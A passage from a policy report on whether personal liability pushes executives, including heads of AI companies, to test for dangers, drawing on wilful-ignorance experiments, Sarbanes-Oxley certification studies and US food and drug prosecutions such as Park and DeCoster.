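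This makes disclosure a weaker protection for the head of an AI company. Shareholders can act on a warning about inventory, but someone who catches a virus built with a model's help could have done little with a warning about the model. Telling a regulator who can delay the release might count for more with a jury, though none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also all begin with the defendant already on trial, and Alderman notes earlier research in which disclosure sometimes made a case more likely to reach trial.

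### Choosing not to know

An executive may be reluctant to test for reasons unrelated to jurors. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed a game to study people who would rather not learn whether they are hurting someone. One player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. A second player, who has no say, gets $1 or $5 depending on the choice.

When choosers could see that option A would leave the other player with $1 and option B would give him $5, 74% gave up a dollar to choose B. In another version, they didn't know which option was better for him, and it was equally likely that A would give him the $5 and nobody would have to sacrifice anything. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. Among choosers whose interests did conflict with the other player's, the share choosing B fell to 37%, and everyone who had stayed ignorant chose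 A.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort of clicking the button. They replaced it with two folders, one that revealed the other player's payoffs and one that didn't, so that ignorance took as much effort as knowledge. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Of the choosers, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the conflicting game, only 22% chose the generous option, compared with 78% when everyone could see the consequences. These percentages are rough because there were only 54 students, half of them passive recipients.

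Larger samples support the basic finding. A 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues combined many such experiments to examine how much chosen ignorance reduces generosity. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) returned to 14 of those studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) avoided learning the consequences of their choice. The rate ranged from 16% to 73%, so the setting matters a great deal.

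Several of the things that change the rate have counterparts in a company:

- People avoid information less when it is cheap and when acting on it would cost them little. An executive may therefore be readier to test for a danger that a simple filter would fix than for one that would end the product.
- They avoid it more when harm is unlikely, and when they are short of time. Both often hold shortly before a product launch.
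- In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose it actively, and fell again when they would see the information unless they opted out. But many of Larson and Capra's students opened the wrong folder quite deliberately, so a default isn't a cure.
- The chance that somebody else will reveal the information changes behaviour in some experiments and fails to deter ignorance in others, which is mixed news for anyone relying on whistleblowers.

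Some people skip the information because they aren't paying attention, which Grossman and Hua think may explain a sizable share of the ignorance. Among those who do want an excuse, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, distinguish people who fear looking selfish, people who think the rules of fairness are looser when the facts are unclear, and people who want to avoid guilt. Liability might influence an executive who fears exposure, but it could do little to influence one who never thought to ask.

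Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) studied whether observers punish people less for harm they chose not to know about. Grossman and Hua summarise the result as showing that ignorance can protect people from blame. If jurors behave like these observers, they will be inclined to blame wilful blindness less than knowledge, and a law that treats them as the same will require jurors to set that distinction aside.

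### Answering for a decision

Personal liability makes executives answerable for their decisions, and psychologists have studied how being answerable affects people's thinking. In the standard review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more self-critically only under rather special conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must learn that they will have to justify themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

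Accountability can have no effect or do harm. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view instead of thinking the question through. People who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for arguments that they were right.

Liability for a disaster meets few of these conditions. A court judges the chief executive years after she committed herself, and only because things turned out badly. If she first considers her liability when a worrying result arrives after the launch date is public, the research predicts that she will focus on defending the launch. A regulator who asked her at the start of development how she planned to look for dangers, and why she had left some tests out, would come much closer to meeting the conditions for self-criticism. But the regulator would have to avoid signalling which answers it preferred, or she would give those answers.

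Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, give another reason why the timing of the threat matters. They draw on psychological research to argue that people usually make such decisions quickly and intuitively, and can serve their own interests without guilt unless the law is prominent in their minds at that moment. Companies largely control whether it is, through deadlines, targets and how they divide responsibility. Arlen and Kornhauser therefore want substantial penalties for individuals, with a high chance of conviction, combined with company penalties that reward self-reporting. Their argument covers employees who knowingly break the law, but declining to order a test is often legal, so the executive may have no rule to think of.

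### From a dollar to a prison sentence

None of these experiments threatened anyone with personal liability. Participants in the laboratory experiments risked only a dollar and some self-respect. The auditor studies measured how jurors treat auditors and did not test whether fear of jurors changes auditors' behavior. The experiments can show that a motive exists, but not how strong it would be in an executive who might go to prison.

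An executive has more at stake than the students did, which could make her either more or less likely to choose ignorance. Many students preferred ignorance although it gave them no legal protection, so an executive who also gains a legal defence from it has one more reason to choose it. But the students' victims lost four dollars. An executive who stays ignorant about a possible epidemic has a far worse outcome to fear, and may find it much harder to tell herself that she did nothing wrong.

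A chief executive also has advisers, unlike the students, who each decided alone in a few minutes. She hears from scientists who want the test and from lawyers who have thought about how its results would look in court. The lawyers could make her ignorance more deliberate than any in the laboratory, or they could warn her that refusing a test her own staff recommended would look worse than a bad result.

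The jury findings need even more adjustment. Viscusi's participants each filled in a survey, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* lists the lack of cross-examination among the reasons mock trials are a weaker guide to real ones. MacCoun adds that such simulations can demonstrate a bias but can't measure its size in actual trials. The participants were also setting damages against a company, but in a criminal case against an executive, the jury decides whether she is guilty and a judge usually sets the sentence. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk and damages than ordinary citizens did, although MacCoun doubts that judges are less prone to hindsight bias.

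Jurors' reaction to a risk analysis would probably matter most under knowledge-based liability, where the document that angers them also proves an element of the crime. Under position-based liability, the prosecutor can convict without the document, and the defense may want to show it to the jury as evidence that the executive took the danger seriously.

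## Chief executives who must sign: evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign for its accounts personally, so that they would find it harder to plead ignorance later. Executives who knowingly sign for false accounts can go to prison.

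### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. As Zito explains in *SOX 302 Certifications*, both state that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains nothing untrue and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that the company has adequate controls, which are routines for catching errors and theft, such as having one employee approve payments and another make them. They state, too, that they have evaluated some of these controls and reported their conclusions. Executives who know less can more easily sign the statement about false figures, because it covers only what they know, but ignorance doesn't make it easier to state that they have evaluated the controls.

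Section 906 requires a second certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules faces criminal penalties of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. If she does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

Section 404 adds an annual report in which management assesses the company's financial controls. The outside auditor has to give an opinion too, but the law exempts smaller companies and some newly listed ones from this requirement (official text on govinfo). In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' reporting, extended the exemption to certain companies with low revenue, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). Managers at these companies still have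 to assess the controls.

How much an executive must have known depends on who brings the case. Criminal prosecutors must prove that she knew the report broke the rules. The SEC can bring a civil case for negligence, and it charged one chief executive, Kushner, who had allegedly signed without reading the report or the certificate. The company's auditors had warned him and other executives about errors in the accounts the day he signed, according to the complaint quoted in Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*.

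Shareholders who sue for fraud need more than a false certificate. Zito describes a 2006 case, *Garfield v. NDC Health*, in which a federal appeals court held that signing one suggests fraudulent intent only if the signer ignored glaring irregularities or other "red flags". In another case, shareholders argued that Congress had wanted to end the "head-in-the-sand" defence. The judge agreed that the Act made it somewhat easier to infer recklessness, but dismissed the case because a signature alone was not enough.

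Section 304 of the Act comes close to position-based liability. If misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, the SEC can take back some of the chief executive's and finance chief's pay and profits from selling shares. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that this applies even when someone else committed the misconduct, according to Simpson Thacher's *Rule 13a-14 Provides the SEC with a Cause of Action Against Executives* (2016).

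### How rarely signers are punished

In the first high-profile criminal trial over a false certificate, the jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, of all charges, as The New York Sun reported in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Prosecutors had extensive evidence against him, and several of the company's financial executives had pleaded guilty. By the Act's tenth anniversary, only a handful of people had faced criminal charges over their certificates, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2012). Prosecutors often preferred familiar fraud charges, and companies had taken steps to shield their top executives from blame.

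By then the SEC had used the certification rule in more than 200 civil cases, but it has used it much less since. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, counts fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024, compared with 784 SEC enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. In the rule's history, the SEC has apparently brought only one case that rested solely on a knowingly false certificate, and none that rested solely on a negligent one. Most of the executives it pursued ran small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe enforcement against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US companies, as "nearly nonexistent".

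So the Act is a test of severe penalties that almost nobody receives. These penalties may still deter executives, who may overestimate their risk, as many outside directors do. Peter Henning, a law professor whom Reuters interviewed in 2012, thought the Act's longer sentences had sharply deterred fraud. But those sentences also apply to fraud in general, so any deterrence he saw may have little to do with the certificates.

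### Passing the signature down

A chief executive can't personally check thousands of accounts. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, in which managers below her sign statements about their own parts of the business, and she relies on these when she signs hers. The Act doesn't require this, but companies do it partly to let their leaders "breathe a little easier", according to Compliance Week.

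In principle, this could bring bad news to the chief executive. A division head who knows her stock records are wrong may keep quiet if nobody asks, but hesitate to sign a statement that they are right. If she refuses, the chief executive has to find out why.

Sub-certification can also protect the chief executive without telling her anything. Lynn (2022), in *One More Anniversary*, points out that prosecutors will struggle to prove she knew the accounts were false if her subordinates had assured her in writing that they were correct. More specific assurances protect her better and are harder for subordinates to give carelessly, so here her interest in protecting herself may coincide with the public's interest in accurate accounts. But the Act was supposed to make the chief executive ultimately responsible, and lawyers saw early on that sub-certification could undermine this. FindLaw's *Please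 Sign Here* warned that responsibility might end up with someone else, or that nobody might know who held it.

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015), which asked how likely employees would be to report a superior's fraud. Participants felt less personal responsibility for reporting the fraud, and were less inclined to do so, when the guilty superior had signed a sub-certification. It made no difference whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its accounts.

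The experiment measured intentions and covered only cases where the person signing is the culprit. It did not test whether honest managers look harder because they have to sign. Still, junior staff are often the ones who know about a fraud, and a process that makes them feel less responsible could deprive the company of its best source of information.

The case of Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, shows that certifications can do little to expose wrongdoing when the people who sign them are involved in it. The SEC alleged that Tenet's senior executives had exploited a loophole in government payments to meet earnings targets and had hidden the strategy from investors. The accused executives had all signed company sub-certifications. Tenet and some of the executives settled, and Tenet paid $10 million without admitting the allegations. Zito reports that an outside analyst exposed the strategy.

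A sub-certification can also turn an internal warning into evidence against the manager who received it. In 2023 the SEC charged the software company SolarWinds and its security chief with fraud over cybersecurity risks that they allegedly knew about, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023). An engineer had identified a gap in the company's remote-access system in 2018, and the security chief allegedly failed to pass the warning up. He also signed quarterly sub-certifications, which the SEC called false in its complaint because of "numerous, documented cybersecurity failures" (quoted in WilmerHale's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*, 2023). The SEC dropped the case before trial. The complaint could have led other security chiefs to pass warnings up more promptly, or to ask engineers to document fewer of them.

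### What came out

The strongest evidence that signing brings problems to light comes from the Act's first two years. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) lists 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness in filings from August 2002 to November 2004. Together they disclosed 493 separate problems. Before the Act, a company generally had to disclose serious control problems publicly only when it changed auditors.

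These disclosures are especially useful because they came before Section 404 took effect, when executives were signing certificates without an auditor's public opinion on their companies' controls. Ge and McVay were not surprised that so many companies disclosed problems, given the criminal penalties for knowingly signing a false certificate.

However, it is hard to say how much of this was due to the threat to executives. The Act introduced the duty to disclose and the personal signature together, and a duty that fell only on the company might have produced many of the same disclosures. Auditors were also still checking the accounts, and companies knew the section 404 reports were coming.

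The disclosures were also fairly rare. Ge and McVay matched 238 of the disclosing companies to a database of about 6,200, roughly 4% of the total. These companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others, and most of the weaknesses came from having too few resources for accounting, often too few qualified staff. An executive can admit to that without much embarrassment and fix it by hiring accountants. The results are weaker evidence of whether she would admit to something that threatened her company's main product.

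### What investors made of the signatures

If signing forced executives to reveal new information, share prices should have moved. A similar requirement that came shortly before the Act provided a good test. In June 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't.

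Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the 688 companies that had to respond by 14 August. More than 95% of them certified on time. The rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble, and share prices didn't react significantly in either group. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Yeager in *FSU researcher*. Griffin and Lont also found no overall gain or loss, though prices became more volatile around the signings.

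By contrast, Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, estimated that certification raised the share prices of 40 banks by 0.85% to 1%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The gain on the day of signing was significant only for banks that signed at least five days before the deadline, perhaps because the first signatures reassured investors about the other banks. Banks whose business was harder for outsiders to assess gained more. Over the following year, analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also moved closer together.

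These studies measure whether investors learned anything, which is only loosely related to whether executives looked harder for problems. If a chief executive spent a month checking her accounts and found them sound, investors who already trusted her would not react. Hirtle's result suggests that a signature can be informative when outsiders have few other ways to judge a company, but it is based on 40 banks over a few weeks when investors were nervous.

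### Companies that kept quiet

To measure how often companies fail to disclose weak controls, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, used restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. They identified companies whose errors had stemmed from weak controls and checked the control reports that had accompanied the faulty accounts. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had generally called their controls effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

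Incentives seem to have affected which companies reported their weaknesses. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report them, as were companies that paid their auditors more for other services. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors were more likely to report them. Newcomers may simply notice problems that others missed, but they also have less to fear from disclosing a problem that their predecessors left behind.

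In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, asked what happened to companies that gave warning. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Among the silent companies, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. One would expect the silent companies to suffer more, since they had told investors that all was well. Instead, those that had warned investors fared no better on any of the four outcomes in the study, and usually worse:

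| What happened | How much more likely if the company had given warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit by investors | 5% to 10% |
| Chief executive or finance chief replaced within a year | 15% to 26% |
| Auditor replaced | 6% to 9% |

These figures come from an American Accounting Association press release, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, which doesn't make clear whether they are percentage points or relative increases. If 30% of companies that gave no warning replaced a top executive, "15% more likely" could mean that either 34.5% or 45% of those that gave warning did. The evidence is also weaker for SEC action than for lawsuits and job losses.

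Rice and colleagues suggest that managers who disclose a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it. That fits the law on shareholder suits, where a weakness that executives have already announced is an obvious red flag. Weber told the UConn School of Business, in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, that the SEC can pursue a company much more easily if its leaders admitted in advance that something was wrong. The gap in the worked example between the penalties for knowing and not knowing also appears in data from real companies.

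Most of these penalties fell on companies, though. The study counted companies that faced SEC action or class actions, and executives seldom pay for either out of their own pockets. The only outcome in the table that clearly fell on executives was losing their jobs, which is a serious personal loss but not personal liability. The study therefore shows that executives had a reason to keep quiet, but not that the reason was fear of fines or prison.

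A later study, *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022), complicates the evidence on job losses. Among companies that restated their accounts, it compared those that had to comply with section 404 to smaller ones that were temporarily exempt. After the Act, the companies that had to comply became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, while the exempt ones became 45% more likely. Pozner and colleagues argue that being subject to a strict law made a company look respectable, so it had less need to show contrition by firing someone. They found no such effect for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts.

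The two studies are compatible, because Rice and colleagues compared companies that warned investors with companies that didn't, while Pozner and colleagues compared companies the rule covered with companies it didn't. Section 404 may protect chief executives in general and still expose those who use it to admit a problem. But Pozner and colleagues start their "after" period in July 2002, more than two years before the first section 404 reports, so the reports' contents can't explain all of the effect they found.

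### Other explanations for the silence

Studying only companies that restated their accounts may make candour look more dangerous than it is. If a company discloses a weakness and fixes it before any serious error reaches its accounts, it never enters the sample. At the 134 companies that gave warning, the warning didn't prevent the error, so boards may have fired executives for failing to fix a known problem rather than for disclosing it. The mock jurors in Viscusi's study were similarly harsh on a company that had calculated a danger and left it in place. In January 2019 the SEC also penalised four companies that had kept disclosing material weaknesses without fixing them, including one that had done so for ten years.

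Companies that gave warning may also have been in worse shape. Rice and Weber found that financial trouble and earlier accounting problems made disclosure more likely, and either could lead to an executive losing her job anyway. Rice and colleagues allowed for the size and duration of the errors and for how badly the share price reacted. They also found the same pattern among companies that showed signs of deliberate misreporting. These findings make it less likely that the companies' condition explains the whole result, but they don't rule it out.

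Many executives who wrongly called their controls effective may not have known about the weakness. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied control problems in records from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, and found that auditors had detected 72% of them and management little more than a quarter. When managers did find a problem, they often rated it as less severe than the auditor did, according to Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors*. The milder ratings could reflect optimism or self-protection, and either would keep a problem below the threshold for disclosure.

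*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that reported weaknesses only in amended versions of their first section 404 reports with 344 that reported them in the original versions. The late reporters were more likely to need to restate their accounts, which suggests that some discovered the weakness only when the error surfaced. But they also tended to pay their auditors relatively more for non-audit work. Honest mistakes are less able to explain this pattern, because such fees give an auditor a reason not to upset the client.

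If executives signed in honest ignorance of most of the problems, that still counts somewhat against the Act, because the signature was meant to make them look, and the threat of prison did not make them investigate well. Weak enforcement partly excuses the Act. Rice and colleagues found no sign that companies were punished more for failing to report a weakness, and there were too few certification cases to frighten many executives. Strict enforcement might have worked better, but it could also have led more executives to keep quiet if the SEC had concentrated on those who provably knew about a problem, since disclosures would have supplied much of its proof.

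### The signature and the audit

After 2004, larger companies had both an executive's signature and an auditor's opinion on their controls, so the effect of either is hard to isolate. Executives at smaller companies signed without the auditor's opinion, which allows a rough comparison. Among companies that had declared their controls effective, restatement rates were 46% higher where only management had assessed them, according to Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009). But small companies differ in other ways, including how many accountants they can afford, so the missing audit may explain only part of the gap.

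Outside auditors can also uncover problems that the signers are hiding. Ege, Donelson and McInnis examined about 14,000 audit opinions on internal controls and 127 frauds that came to light within three years of those opinions. Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the frauds came to light, and three-quarters of those 36 were already under way at the time. The legal cases named the chief executive in 111 of the 127 frauds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017). An executive who is committing fraud is unlikely to disclose it in a certification. Auditors gave no such warning before the other 91 frauds came to light, so their opinions were useful but far from reliable.

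Together with the 72% figure, this suggests that outsiders brought out much of what the Act revealed, although the early disclosures show that some problems emerged before auditors had to report on controls. A law that made AI executives sign safety statements without requiring an outside check might therefore copy only the less effective part of the Act.

### From accounts to danger tests

Accountants had a fairly precise definition of a material weakness. Under the rules that Ge and McVay describe, it was a control problem that left more than a remote chance of a significant error going uncaught. If one existed, the auditor had to give an adverse opinion, as discussed in *Auditing Standard No. 2* from the PCAOB, the body that the Act created to oversee auditors. Nine large accounting firms also published a shared method for grading control problems, as IAS Plus reported in *Framework for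 evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004). Managers and auditors still often disagreed about how serious the same problem was.

Dangerous-capability evaluations have no settled standard of this kind. The OpenAI model that SecureBio tested far outscored experts on virology questions, but no rule sets the score at which a model is too dangerous to release. An executive who had to certify that her model posed no serious danger could choose an easier test, or decide that a worrying score did not indicate serious danger. A prosecutor would then struggle to prove that her statement was false, let alone that she knew it was.

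False accounts also tend to come out eventually. The company runs out of cash, or a new finance chief can't reconcile the figures, and a restatement shows that the earlier certificate was wrong. Rice and Weber could identify silent companies only because those companies had restated their accounts. But if an AI executive wrongly certifies a model as safe and nobody misuses it, nothing exposes her mistake. Even if somebody does misuse it, investigators may be unable to tell how much the model helped.

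Fixing the problem may also be harder for an AI company. Many companies in the early disclosures could hire accountants and keep selling the same products, while an AI company that finds a dangerous capability might have to delay or abandon its most valuable model. Its chief executive would then have more reason than a typical Sarbanes-Oxley signer to avoid finding it, and the certificate she signed would be vaguer.

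## Prosecutions of drug, device and food executives

An executive who signs false accounts can often escape prosecution because nobody can prove what she knew. US food and drug law has tried to remove that defence since the 1940s through the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Executives should gain nothing from ignorance under this doctrine, so this kind of personal liability should bring danger to light.

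The offence does not require knowledge, but what an executive knew affects whom prosecutors charge, what juries hear and how judges sentence.

### Convicting someone who didn't know

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments broke a 1938 law against selling drugs that are adulterated (impure or below standard) or misbranded (wrongly labelled). The jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, even though nobody claimed he had known about the adulterated drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority reasoned that Congress would rather put the burden on people who had "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" than on a public that couldn't protect itself.

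That argument is about information, because a drug seller can find out what is in the bottle and a patient can't, so the law gives the seller a reason to check. The Court declined to define which employees were responsible enough to be guilty, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide sensibly. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal, and that Congress should have to say so clearly if it wanted to punish people who had not knowingly done wrong.

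The 1938 law also contained an early safe harbour, which spared a seller the penalties if he had received the drug in good faith with a supplier's signed guarantee that it was sound. No such guarantee protected Dotterweich. Like the sub-certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley, a guarantee protects its holder without requiring him to check anything.

The modern version of the doctrine comes from a case about rodents in the warehouses of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Acme's president, John Park, about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found similar conditions in a Baltimore warehouse, including mouse droppings beside bales of lime Jello. After another FDA letter, Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was taking care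 of it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner, but still with rodents and contaminated food.

A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under that decision, the prosecutor has to prove that a violation occurred, that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Executives have a duty to seek out violations as well as fix the ones they hear about.

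An executive can defend himself by offering evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. The Court accepted that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but thought he could deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

This defence could reward an executive for arranging to have little control, but a chief executive would struggle to use it. Park was convicted even though he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates".

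However, Park's claim that he had trusted his staff brought his knowledge into the trial, so the prosecutor could show the jury the 1970 letter warning him that his system wasn't working. The Court defended this partly on the ground that jurors may want more than a company's bylaws before they find someone blameworthy. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive was warned, but such proof evidently helps their case.

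### The barns and the eggs

The case most relevant to testing is the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The company periodically tested its hens and barns for salmonella. Some tests came back positive in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until autumn 2010.

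A positive result from a barn doesn't prove that the eggs are contaminated. The company had to test the eggs to find that out, and the law didn't require it to until July 2010. It tested them once, in April 2009, after a Minnesota restaurant that bought its eggs had an outbreak, and the sample was negative. Otherwise the company neither tested its eggs nor kept them off the market until July 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 56,000 Americans fell ill from contaminated eggs that year. When the FDA tested the company's eggs, it found salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

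Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. The government conceded that its investigation had found nobody at the company who knew. The judge still fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison. The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

So ignorance of the crucial fact didn't protect the DeCosters. But the trial judge found that they had ignored the positive barn tests and had known that their employees deceived and bribed inspectors. He concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive", which suggests that an executive who really was unaware might have stayed out of prison.

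The three appeal judges disagreed about how much the law requires:

- Judge Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, held that the offence doesn't require knowledge, but also concluded that the DeCosters had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak.
- Judge Gruender agreed with the result but thought that *Park* requires negligence before a court can convict an executive for what subordinates did.
- Judge Beam thought it unconstitutional to imprison people who lacked a guilty mind. He pointed out that the tests had been voluntary for most of the period and that salmonella is a constant problem on egg farms.

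According to FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* (2016), all three judges seemed to agree that the Constitution forbids imprisoning an executive merely for being someone's superior.

If Gruender is right, the doctrine is a negligence rule. Such a rule need not weaken an executive's reason to test if courts meet Shavell's condition by treating avoidable ignorance as a failure of care. This court did so when it endorsed the finding that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" that the eggs needed testing.

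The court could tell that the DeCosters should have tested their eggs because their barns had tested positive, and they had those results only because they had chosen to test the barns. A farmer who had never tested anything would have left the court less evidence. A rule that punishes people for ignoring warning signs makes it legally safer to run a follow-up test than to skip it, but it may make the initial test riskier to run.

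Two facts limit this worry. Inspectors could see live rodents, holes in the walls and manure piled to the rafters in the barns, so a farmer without test results would still have had to explain those conditions. The DeCosters' own experience also shows that an early test can help a farmer remove the danger. After their Maine farms tested positive for salmonella in 2008, they followed their consultants' advice and got rid of it. The prosecution followed from their conduct in Iowa, where they had a similar warning and hired the same consultants but, the court found, didn't fully carry out the recommendations.

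### Twelve years without federal money

A misdemeanour under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison. A violation becomes a felony, with up to three years, if the person intended to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under the same law. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent for a repeat violation. An executive convicted over something she didn't know about therefore faces a felony charge for a second violation, even if she didn't know about that one either, which gives her a strong reason to look harder for problems after the first conviction.

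The US health department can exclude people in the drug industry from federal health programmes such as Medicare, which may be a worse penalty for them than prison. The programmes won't pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so few drug companies can employ one as a senior executive.

Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012) describes how the Justice Department prosecuted three executives of Purdue Frederick, which had marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than it was. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to fraudulent misbranding, a felony. Its president, chief lawyer and former medical director pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to prevent the fraud.

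Some Purdue salespeople told doctors that it was hard to extract the drug from OxyContin tablets for injection. Purdue's own study, which was among the facts the company accepted with its plea, found that about 68% of the drug came out of a crushed tablet. The executives admitted that they had held positions of responsibility, but did not admit knowing of the false claims. Some prosecutors had wanted to charge them with felonies, according to an internal memo from 2006 that became public in 2018. The misdemeanour charge let the government convict the executives without a trial over what they had known.

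The three paid $34.5 million between them and received probation, and the department then excluded them for twelve years. They sued, and lost on the main point in *Friedman v. Sebelius*. The appeals court agreed that the department could exclude people for a misdemeanour connected with fraud, even though their offence required no fraudulent intent. But it found the length of the exclusion "arbitrary and capricious" because the department hadn't properly explained it, and sent the case back (Fleder, 2012, *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*).

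Exclusion matters for the incentive to test because it can be severe even without proof of knowledge. The appeal judges in *DeCoster* called three months in prison "relatively short" and doubted that a misdemeanour gravely damages a reputation, but they were not considering any further civil penalties, and an egg farmer doesn't depend on Medicare. For a drug executive, exclusion makes the consequences of not knowing worse, and the worked example suggested that this would make her test.

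### Executives who had the evidence

Other prosecutions concern executives who had plenty of evidence of danger. Synthes, a medical device company, and its subsidiary Norian made a bone cement that surgeons used in spinal operations, although the FDA had not authorised trials of it for that purpose. Prosecutors alleged that in the company's pilot studies, the cement caused clots when mixed with human blood, and clots lodged in a pig's lungs. The company had surgeons try the cement on patients without seeking permission for a proper trial. Three patients died soon after their operations, according to WHYY's *Execs head to jail for flouting corporate responsibility*.

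The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011) reports that four former Synthes executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and hoped for probation. The judge fined each $100,000. He sent the former president of Synthes North America and the former head of the spine division to prison for nine months, the vice president of operations for eight, and the head of regulatory affairs for five.

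These sentences are longer than the DeCosters'. The offence the four executives admitted to did not require them to know of the wrongdoing, but the judge punished them for what they knew and did, and their positions had little to do with his reasons. *Judge reaffirms 9-month sentence of Synthes executive* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2011) reports that he wrote that the head of the spine division had "personally participated" in an elaborate scheme.

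*Former Synthes Exec Sentenced to Eight Months* reports that the judge accepted that the vice president of operations had made some attempts to speak out. The judge thought he should have done more. His sentence was one month shorter than those of his two most senior colleagues and three months longer than that of the man he supervised. An executive reading this would learn that a half-hearted objection reduces a sentence very little. She might conclude that she should object more forcefully, or that she would be better off not hearing about such problems.

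At Acclarent, another device company, the internal evidence was mainly about the product's intended use rather than a hidden danger. The FDA had cleared the device to hold a patient's sinuses open after surgery, but prosecutors said the company really designed and sold it to deliver a steroid. In 2016 a jury acquitted the former chief executive, William Facteau, and the former head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of every felony fraud charge but convicted each man of ten misdemeanours. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023. Here the rule did work as designed, since both men were fined heavily although the jury hadn't found that they meant to deceive anyone.

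### "Plausible deniability"

Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measured lead in blood. One of them, LeadCare II, performed more than half of all US blood lead tests from 2013 to 2017. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy, Wire Fraud*, describes almost every kind of suppression discussed in this report.

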